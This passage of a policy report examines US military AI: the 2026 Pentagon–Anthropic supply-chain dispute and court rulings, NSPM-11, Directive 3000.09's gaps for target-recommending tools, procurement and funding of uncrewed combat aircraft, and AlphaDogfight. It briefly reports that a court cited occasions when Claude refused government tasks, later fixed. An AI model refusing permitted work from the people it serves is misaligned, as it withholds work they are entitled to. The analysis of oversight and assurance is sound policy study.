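This brought the department into conflict with Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading laboratory to deploy models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply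 Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic's reason for the limit on weapons was that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The department did not have to dispute this. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, it argued that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how it operates. This is a serious argument, because elected officials, unlike a laboratory's executives, answer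 to voters for the use of force, and a commander can't plan around software that may refuse a task in the middle of an operation. But requiring that a use be lawful sets no standard of reliability. A legal weapon can still often hit the wrong aircraft, and the company that trained the model may know this before the buyer does.

The courts have split, partly because the department used two different laws. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down a designation made under a statute that covers sabotage by "an adversary". She found that the department could choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Days before designating the company, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to supply its technology, which Lin thought was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD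 Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The government had also argued that Anthropic might keep a back door into deployed models, but Lin found that it had none.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the department under a 2018 law on procurement security, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the judges also cited occasions when the model had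 refused government tasks, though Anthropic had later fixed these. The firm criticises the ruling and asks whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk too.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse argued that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court decides, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it on department work.

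The dispute complicates the idea that commercial motives weaken safety. Anthropic risked a large military contract to keep a safety limit that its customer wanted removed. A reputation for caution may also help it sell to other customers, so the choice may not have been selfless. The effect on other companies may matter more. Seventeen former national security officials, among them the former intelligence director Avril Haines, told the court that no company can keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their brief. One test of their prediction is whether other laboratories quietly dropped limits on military use after March 2026.

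### The president's memorandum

On 5 June the president applied the department's position more widely. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. This description goes slightly further than the memorandum, which requires a repeated pattern of conduct.

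The ban on changes without government approval could help oversight. Once an officer has learned a planning tool's weaknesses, the vendor could not replace the model without approval. The ban also makes the 30-day target harder to meet, because the government has to approve each new version quickly.

NSPM-11 is much more explicit about assurance than Hegseth's memorandum. It requires all AI that the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action", which is close to human oversight. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is roughly what AI researchers mean by alignment. The president also ordered agencies to prioritise research into these four properties and to produce standard testing methods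 within 120 days. So an official document can push for both faster adoption and more assurance research. However, some of the assurance work depends on funding from Congress. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also reports that NSPM-11 reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements.

### Directive 3000.09 and tools that only recommend

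Directive 3000.09, the main US rule on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012, and the U.S. Department of Defense last revised it in January 2023. It does not ban any particular weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense at the time. If the law permits a fully autonomous weapon and the "any lawful use" clause prevents the vendor from forbidding it, one of the main remaining checks is this directive, which the department can rewrite or waive.

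The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Both kinds must pass realistic tests. They must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for input. Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show them how to switch functions on and off.

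Autonomous weapons usually need two further approvals. The department's policy chief, its research chief and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. The policy chief, the vice-chairman and the acquisition chief must then approve it before fielding. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive these reviews, but not the directive's testing rules. The Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive those rules as well, because they are not statutory, but Hegseth doesn't explain how the board's waiver power relates to the deputy secretary's.

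Applied to the systems in this field, the definitions give roughly these results:

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Command-post software that drafts strike plans | Probably not, if it is not part of a weapon system | No |
| Software in a fighter's weapon system that points out possible targets for the pilot to choose | Yes, as semi-autonomous | No |
| Armed uncrewed jet told to attack one particular flight of enemy aircraft | Yes, as semi-autonomous | No |
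| Armed uncrewed jet told to attack any aircraft of a certain model | Yes, as autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles, under an operator's supervision | Yes, as autonomous | No, exempt |

A tool that only recommends targets can therefore fall outside much of the directive. Suppose software lists 100 targets and an officer approves each one in ten seconds. The officer finishes in under 17 minutes and has formally selected every target, so a weapon that strikes only those targets counts as semi-autonomous. If the officer approves whatever appears on the screen, the software has in effect made the selection. The directive requires training that prepares operators to use judgment, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing a target.

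CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. This would require more reviews, possibly of software that does little more than sort a list, so the department would have to decide what counts as targeting software. The word "intended" creates another gap, because a weapon that could operate autonomously does not need senior review if nobody intends it to. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander under pressure could change such a policy much faster than an engineer could redesign the weapon.

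NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by late November. Careful drafting or internal disagreement could have delayed it, or a new version may exist but be unpublished. Gallego had objected to the pace in his June letter and asked for answers by 26 June. He warned of the danger to civilians and friendly troops, and said an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an accident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. He also asked how the new text would guard against harm from targeting recommendations made by decision-support systems, which the current directive only partly covers.

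If Congress wrote limits into law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but its approval does not make them law.

### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A planning tool built only for an air force is therefore exempt, but a general-purpose model also sold to banks and hospitals is still subject to the Act in those markets. European armed forces must still follow national rules and the laws of war.

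The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched and more than 50 states endorsed, applies more broadly. It addresses military AI in general, so it can cover decision support, and it asks states to train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias. It is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett writes that the American emphasis on decision speed tends to make agreement with multinational norms a lower priority, which may limit the influence of such commitments.

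Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. They work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. They are now drafting elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. No treaty on these weapons was in force by the time of the conference. A treaty might still leave out planning software, because the talks are about weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

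China's official 2021 position paper on military AI calls for weapons to stay under human control. Its 2022 paper for the Geneva talks lists five features of the autonomous weapons China considers unacceptable. One is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so an uncrewed jet that its pilot can recall seems to fall outside the description. The British defence ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, is broader and applies to AI throughout defence, including tools that only advise. Of these documents, it comes closest to closing the gap in Directive 3000.09, though it is an internal rule that the ministry can change.

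### When delay costs lives

Slow approval can harm soldiers, so pressure on testing is not always dangerous. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Soldiers on a base without protection against drones remain exposed while officials repeat a test that another service has already run. Hegseth argued in September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

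Suppose a counter-drone system would save two lives a month and testing it takes six months, so waiting would mean 12 more deaths. If testing has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 60 people, it saves 6 lives on average, and the department should field the system sooner. If the fault would kill 200, testing saves 20 on average and is worth the wait. The claim that delay is the greater risk therefore doesn't hold as a general rule. Commanders may also have a third choice, such as using the system for a few months only where a fault could do little harm.

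A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September is much closer to this kind of reasoning than his January strategy. It covers counter-drone systems and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can grant temporary approval when tests point to "low or manageable risk", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The department's release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memorandum does not authorise "compromises to public or Service member safety".

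This approach saves time mainly by reusing evidence, which is safer than not gathering it. It still favours approval, because officials who turn down a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, and those who don't answer within 30 days can expect the matter to reach Hegseth's office. Reusing old results is also riskier for software that engineers keep retraining than for a gun or a radar.

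Fast updates can improve safety. Directive 3000.09 requires developers to show that they can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The department has also kept review in some areas. An instruction that took effect on 8 September treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a human to approve any AI-made change to functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

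### What an audit of ten projects found

Documents like these are good evidence of what leaders want and which rules apply on paper, but they can't show whether a test team that asked for six weeks got two, or whether an officer reads a plan before approving it. Finding that out requires asking the people doing the work, which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, did on a small scale in 2026.

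KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results of a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and tools that help with tactical decisions. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six "responsible AI" tenets, which date from 2021. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

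Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and the officials were describing their own work. The auditors also had no matching survey from before Hegseth's memorandum, so they can't show that it caused the gaps. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach the tenets, but by February 2026 it had filled only three and was unlikely to fill the rest.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not a binding instruction. Hegseth's strategy is also a memo, but it sets deadlines, requires monthly reports to the deputy secretary and is linked to future funding. That gives a project manager who is short of time reason to put the speed targets first. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment.

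## Funding records from the 1980s to 2026

Hegseth's plan to fund AI projects according to how much people use them assumes that funding directs development. US defence budgets can help test this, because the Pentagon has paid for two large efforts to put AI into aircraft and command posts, one in the 1980s and one now. The budgets can show whether spending followed the military and commercial motives. Its effect on what researchers worked on is harder to establish, because that depends on what they would have done without the money.

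### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme costing about $1 billion to develop machine intelligence and the chips and computers to run it. The programme was a response to Japan's "fifth generation" computer project, which US officials saw as a challenge to their country's lead in technology. Britain responded with its own programme, and a group of US companies set up a joint research venture. Because companies without a military motive reacted in much the same way as the Pentagon, some of this research would probably have gone ahead without military money.

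*Strategic Computing* (2002), by the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes an ambition to build a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. Different companies and universities would develop the parts, and DARPA would bring them together, much as NASA had done for the Apollo moon landings. By 1985 DARPA had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions, or about $1.1 million a project. Half were in industry, and half in universities and government laboratories.

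DARPA tied the research to military applications, including a self-driving Army vehicle and the Pilot's Associate, a cockpit decision aid for Air Force fighter pilots. The cockpit aid relied on facts and rules written by engineers rather than patterns learned from data. Banks and Lizza (1991) describe its five cooperating parts in *Pilot's Associate*. One part assessed the situation outside, and another assessed the state of the aircraft. A tactics planner responded to immediate threats, while a mission planner determined how those threats affected the plan agreed before take-off. An interface connected these four parts to the pilot.

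If an enemy radar locks on to the fighter while one of its engines is overheating, the first assessor identifies the radar and the second reports that full power is unavailable. The tactics planner therefore suggests a descending turn instead of a climb that needs full power. The mission planner checks whether the aircraft still has enough fuel to reach its target. The interface must then show all this on a display that the pilot can read in a second or two.

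The aid also had to infer the pilot's goal. Its designers used a plan-goal graph, a diagram that links each goal to the plans that could achieve it. If the pilot turned hard and released decoys, the software could trace those actions to the goal of escaping a missile and display the information he needed to do so. This saved him from typing in his intentions during a fight. But if the software inferred the wrong goal, it could hide information he needed.

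Contractors demonstrated the Pilot's Associate in simulators, but the Air Force never put the complete system into a service fighter. The programme therefore produced working software and lessons about design, but no evidence on whether the aid helped pilots in combat. Much of the difficulty was in getting the separate software modules, and the teams that designed them, to communicate.

Air combat led researchers to work on software that could reason in real time and to study how pilots take in information. The work on faster reasoning is capability research. Work on displays is harder to classify, because hiding clutter helps pilots act sooner but also limits what they can check.

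### What outlasted the programme

By the late 1980s it was clear that DARPA would not get the machine it had planned. Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, cut AI funding deeply because he did not think AI was the next big advance. The military need had not changed, as the Cold War was still on and fighter pilots had no more time to decide than in 1983. Continued funding depended both on that need and on whether the people in charge believed the technology would work.

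The self-driving Army vehicle and a sister project at Carnegie Mellon University laid much of the groundwork for today's driverless cars. The initiative also paid for DART, a tool that planners used from 1991 to schedule the movement of troops and supplies. According to an often-repeated estimate, by 1995 DART had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous 30 years. That estimate depends heavily on how planners would have managed without DART. Still, DART may have been the initiative's most valuable product, although it had little to do with split-second decisions.

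The Army adapted the cockpit work for helicopters. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes the Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million contract for a cockpit that rearranged its displays to suit the pilot's current task. Civil industry also took up the idea. *Abnormal Situation Management* reports a $16.6 million project, with federal civil funding, in which Honeywell, the seven largest US petrochemical companies and two software firms worked to help plant staff deal with dangerous faults. Honeywell planned to reuse technology from both military aids.

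A refinery operator facing dozens of alarms has a problem similar to a pilot's. The petrochemical companies already had a strong commercial reason to prevent accidents, and military research gave them a method. In this case, money spent on helping pilots fight also contributed to civil safety research, which a simple count of military and safety projects would not show.

### Paying for uncrewed wingmen

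Funding is now much larger. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Air Force asked Congress for about $2.5 billion for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) alone. The whole Strategic Computing Initiative cost roughly that much over ten years, adjusted for inflation, although much of the CCA money is for buying aircraft. The Air Force had already spent almost $1.91 billion developing CCA since fiscal 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*.

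| CCA money | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, regular budget | $151 million | Approved |
| Fiscal 2026, one-time package | $677 million | Approved |
| Fiscal 2027, research and development | $1.37 billion | Requested |
| Fiscal 2027, purchases | $996.5 million | Requested |
| Fiscal 2027, advance purchases for 2028 | $150 million | Requested |

The 2026 figures come from Defense Daily and the 2027 figures from Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026). Military Times gives a total of $2.37 billion for 2027, which appears to leave out the advance purchases. The U.S. Air Force's *Budget request directs $338.8 billion to DAF* gives a higher total of $2.7 billion, an increase of $1.7 billion, which implies about $1 billion for 2026, compared with $828 million in the table. The official totals exceed the table by similar amounts in both years,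 so the Air Force probably counts some related spending that the other sources leave out. On either count, the 2027 request is between two and a half and just over three times the 2026 funding.

Congress had not approved any of the 2027 request by late November 2026. The House bill includes $977 million for buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), 2% less than the Air Force wanted, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*. The Senate committee released its own bill on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that the committee had not set a date to debate it and that the government was running on a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December. Such laws normally continue existing programmes but do not allow new production to start.

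One-time packages are an unreliable way to fund a fleet. In fiscal 2026, such a package supplied 82% of the CCA money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of the package's money almost a year after Congress passed it. It also argues that companies invest more of their own money when they can count on steady annual budgets.

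The administration has nevertheless asked for another package, including $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The infrastructure request is about 18 times the CCA request. The Senate Appropriations Committee would instead put some of the drone money into the regular budget. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an extra $3 billion for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Working Group, which works on drones.

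These sums support the claim that military motives drive investment, but speed is only part of the motive for CCA. Military Times describes the problem as a shortage of aircraft, since crewed fighters alone can't provide enough combat power against China. The Air Force wants jets that it can accept losing and that take risks in place of pilots. It would need mission autonomy even if enemies made decisions much more slowly, because one pilot can't fly several extra jets by hand.

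### What the June contracts reward

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave production contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and to Anduril for the FQ-44A, whose prototypes were the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. Under the current plan, each crewed fighter commands two CCA, but tests and simulations suggest that one pilot could manage three to five.

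The Air Force has not published the value of the contracts. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) reports an outside estimate of $4.5 billion, the cost of 150 aircraft at the original target of $30 million each. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, said the price was classified but roughly below that target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. At $30 million each, the money for 2027 purchases would buy 33 aircraft, close to the analysts' estimate of about 30. A fleet of 1,000 would cost up to $30 billion before fuel, repairs and software licences.

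The two companies will keep competing after the award. Helfrich said the number of aircraft the Air Force orders from each company will depend partly on how well that company can deliver "capability at speed and scale". The Air Force made the award four months early, about two months after a YFQ-42A crashed and General Atomics had to correct its software. Helfrich said the crash played no part in the decision to choose both firms. The decision could still be sound if the correction worked, but it shows that a company can be chosen soon after one of its aircraft crashes.

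General Atomics and Anduril both spent money before they had an order. General Atomics said it was already well into manufacturing, and Anduril had spent two years developing its production line alongside the aircraft. Investors have also backed newer firms in the expectation of future orders. In 2025 Shield AI raised $240 million at a valuation of $5.3 billion, and Helsing raised €600 million. A valuation mostly reflects what investors expect a firm to earn later, so a small contract that is likely to lead to larger ones can be worth far more to a start-up than the contract price. This gives a firm that will soon need more capital a strong reason to show progress quickly.

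### How the shared interface works

A fighter's software has traditionally come with the aircraft, so an air force that dislikes the software has to ask the same company to change it. The Air Force is buying the aircraft and mission autonomy for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) separately, which lets it update the software without redesigning the jet (DefenseScoop, *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*, 2026). The two are connected through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of technical rules that the government owns and every supplier must follow.

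A-GRA sets a common form for the instructions a jet accepts and the information it sends back, and the autonomy software has to use the same form. Connecting two kinds of aircraft to software from six suppliers would otherwise take 12 separate pieces of engineering, but with a standard, each of the eight products has to be fitted to it only once. In February 2026 the Air Force said it had used A-GRA to put autonomy software on both prototypes and called this proof that software could move between suppliers and aircraft, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

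Six companies are now eligible to sell mission autonomy for the CCA: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. The Air Force is paying Anduril, Collins and Shield AI to compete first, in two six-month rounds. After the first round it may keep only one or two of them, and it plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It can still buy licences from any of the six over the next six years. A supplier collects its full licence fee only if its software provides a combat capability that meets operators' needs and reflects their feedback.

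This arrangement rewards companies for pleasing pilots quickly and cheaply. The Air Force chose the first three companies for their ability to meet "aggressive schedule and affordability requirements". Pilots' feedback can also protect safety, since they don't want a wingman that turns towards them without warning. If a supplier ignores complaints, the Air Force can turn to another.

But pilots can only complain about faults they have seen. If a fault appears once in every 1,000 flights, a trial of 100 flights has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A fleet of 150 aircraft, each flying 50 times a year, would encounter it seven or eight times annually. A company that spent two of its six months looking for that fault would have less time to improve what the pilots notice, and might lose to a rival that did not look. The Air Force could correct this by testing each supplier's software in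 the same rare and difficult situations and tying part of the fee to the results. A common interface makes this comparison cheaper.

The interface doesn't make every combination of software and aircraft safe. Software trained on a jet that turns tightly may misjudge a turn in a heavier one, even if every message between software and aircraft follows the rules. Even when a supplier can be replaced quickly, someone still has to test the replacement properly.

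### Estimating the balance between capability and assurance

The published totals in the CCA request don't divide research and development money between capability and assurance, so sorting the budget lines can't show the balance between them. The request includes $1.15 billion for aircraft and advance purchases, or 46% of the total, and $1.37 billion for research and development. Assurance could receive a tenth of the research and development money ($137 million) or a third (about $457 million), and either would fit the public figures.

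Even in a detailed budget, some spending would count as both. For example, a test flight can check whether a CCA follows a pilot's orders and also collect data to improve it. The $46 billion for AI infrastructure is also hard to divide, because the same computers can train a model or test one. Companies also pay for some testing themselves, and classified programmes may include much of either kind of research.

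Totals for defence AI as a whole are no more reliable. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024, while Bloomberg Government had estimated $5 billion for AI research in 2020. Spending is unlikely to have fallen so much during four years of growing interest, so the two figures almost certainly cover different activities. The share spent on assurance could be nearly three times as high if calculated from the smaller total instead of the larger one.

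The think tank CSIS has put defence at about 2% of AI evaluation efforts. This figure compares defence with civil uses of AI and doesn't show how defence agencies divide their own money. A ministry could spend half its AI budget on testing and still account for 2% of all evaluations if civil laboratories ran many more. If the count covers only public evaluations, it also misses classified ones, which probably make up a larger share in defence than in banking or medicine.

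So the public record can't give a ratio, but it offers better evidence about incentives. The Air Force has published how schedule, cost and operator feedback affect which CCA software it chooses and what it pays, but it has published no separate reward for finding rare faults. Hegseth has halved the staff of the office that independently judges tests. Together these make it more likely that assurance gets too little funding, though a large classified test programme could change that judgement.

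### What military research calls asked for

Research calls, in which an agency describes the work it wants to fund, provide more detail than budgets. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied calls that the Defense Department issued between 2007 and 2023. They downloaded 46,175 calls from a US government database, selected the 9,292 from the Defense Department and kept the 7,187 documents in PDF form. They then used keyword searches and software that groups similar texts to find calls to read closely.

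The analysis identified the aims that officials expressed but did not measure how common each aim was, so nobody can calculate a capability share from its results. The calls also describe what agencies hoped to fund, which may differ from the grants they awarded.

They mainly argue that the Pentagon steers even basic research, which is supposed to seek knowledge without a particular product in mind. In a 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the Pentagon asked for "blue sky" research but required a connection to long-term national security needs. Through another basic research programme, on networks of battlefield devices, it conveyed its interest in speed directly to researchers by asking for systems with "dynamics that exceed human op-tempos", meaning systems that work faster than people can run a military operation.

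The neuroscience part of the Vannevar Bush fellowship also changed direction. In 2016 it covered pilots and soldiers who were short of sleep or overloaded with data, and brain-computer interfaces that could help people recover from head injuries. In later years the interfaces were for connecting military personnel to AI systems, and most of the topic concerned how brain research could contribute to AI, so a neuroscientist who wanted to study recovery from injury had less reason to apply.

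Military officials also often followed researchers' interests when deciding what to fund. Widder and colleagues found that techniques such as generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other, appeared in military funding calls shortly after they became popular in universities. Because influence ran in both directions, Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment."

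Basic research is a small part of military spending. Widder and colleagues cite 2022 figures in which basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development money. Basic research received about a third as much as applied, or less than 2.5% of the total. Most of the money went to developing and improving military systems. Companies do much of that work, and public calls for research proposals give little information about it.

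A university can depend heavily on Pentagon money. Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. In a debate over the ethics of this money, its computer science school counted an autonomous military vehicle called Crusher as "non-weapons" research because the university had not mounted a weapon on it. Only two universities received more Pentagon money, so Carnegie Mellon's dependence may not be typical.

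### The Pentagon's doubts about deep learning

Officials often worried about reliability in the calls. In 2017 and 2018 the Pentagon was sceptical of deep learning, which trains large networks of simple mathematical units on data and is the technique behind most recent AI. One call referred to its "crippling fragility", and several banned researchers from using it. From about 2020 officials became much keener on it, though they still wrote that small changes in conditions could easily defeat it and that it offered few guarantees about its behaviour.

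Widder and colleagues call this pattern the "one small problem" caveat. An official praises a technology, admits that it has a serious flaw and uses the flaw to justify more research. In their view, this makes military AI look inevitable when the flaw may be fundamental. But an agency that took safety seriously would also look for flaws and pay researchers to fix them, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the motive is safety or continued funding. Evidence that the Pentagon fielded systems before fixing their known flaws would make the caveat look more like a way to keep funding going.

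DARPA has funded substantial research on assurance. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, developed methods for explaining models' outputs and tested whether the explanations helped people. Assured Autonomy sought ways to check systems that learn, including monitors that detect when a machine is operating outside the conditions it was trained for. A later programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, worked on defences against inputs designed to cause a model to make errors. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning combines learned models with explicit rules, partly because rules are easier to check.

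These programmes are good evidence that military money pays for more than speed and firepower. An air force has a particular reason to worry about deception because an enemy will deliberately try to fool its sensors, a threat the maker of a photo app can mostly ignore. The programmes are weaker evidence that deployed systems are safe, because a monitor developed at a university protects a pilot only if a contractor builds it into the aircraft. The CCA software competition offers contractors no published fee for doing so.

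Research on human-machine teams can also neglect how well the human understands the machine. In 2020 DARPA called for ways to estimate people's emotions from the video, sound and movement recorded by cameras worn on their heads. Software that detects when a pilot is overwhelmed might sensibly show him less information, as the designers of the Pilot's Associate hoped. But human oversight depends on the pilot understanding the software, and a better model of his mood doesn't improve that understanding.

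### Research that money added or redirected

Military money can fund research that would not otherwise have happened, or it can draw scientists away from other subjects. A single grant can do both, for example if a laboratory hires two new students but its professor gives up an older project. A new programme on drone tactics does not reduce existing research on safety assurance unless it draws people away from that work.

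The self-driving vehicle of the 1980s looks mostly like added research, because companies had no driverless cars to sell and few other customers would have paid for a machine that drove slowly across open ground. The change in the neuroscience fellowship looks more like redirection, at least of the money, because AI became part of a programme that had previously covered recovery from injury. It is unknown whether any individual scientist changed subject. Some may have continued the same research after adding a paragraph about AI to their applications.

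A better test would compare research groups that narrowly won a military grant with groups that narrowly missed one. If both had published similar work before, and the winners then wrote more about combat planning and less about reliability, that would be strong evidence that the grants had redirected their research. This test requires both the winning and the rejected applications, so the calls alone are not enough.

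The history of deep learning helps separate military influence from commercial influence. The technique spread quickly through companies and universities in the late 2010s, while some Pentagon officials were refusing to fund it for military problems. Their enthusiasm came later, so it can't explain the earlier growth. Commercial demand appears to have set much of the direction of general-purpose AI, and the Pentagon has become a large customer. Hegseth's order to adopt new commercial models within 30 days would make the Pentagon more dependent on what civilian laboratories choose to study.

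Without military buyers, there would be little reason to develop mission autonomy for fighters, because no airline needs software that can attack another aircraft. The Pentagon therefore has far more power over the assurance of a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) than over that of a chatbot. It could, for example, use the terms of the second six-month round to require Anduril, Collins and Shield AI to spend longer looking for rare faults.

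## Trials of the machines

Frank Kendall, the US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, has said that tests of AI in dogfights helped persuade him to go ahead with the CCA programme. In December 2023 he also argued for speed, saying, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." He said people could watch the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports both remarks. The trials have therefore influenced spending, and officials use them to argue against human intervention in combat.

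### AlphaDogfight

In 2019 DARPA began a programme called Air Combat Evolution (ACE) to develop AI that pilots could trust in close-range air combat. Its first step was the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition in which eight teams wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 against one opponent. The teams met in October 2019 and January 2020, then online for the finals on 18–20 August 2020 (DARPA, 2020). *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* (Host, 2020) reports that in the first round their programs fought five written by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which hosted the event. Later the teams' programs fought each other.

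The winning software, from the Maryland defence contractor Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the developers of Lockheed Martin's runner-up, reports that their software also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. If the pilots had an even chance in each fight, they would lose all ten about once in a thousand tries, so luck is a poor explanation.

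Lockheed Martin's software learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a reward. The simulator gave a reward only for pointing the aircraft's nose at a nearby opponent, which an untrained program almost never manages, so the engineers added rewards for useful steps toward that goal. They trained three networks to fly well in different situations, and a fourth to choose which of the three should fly at any moment.

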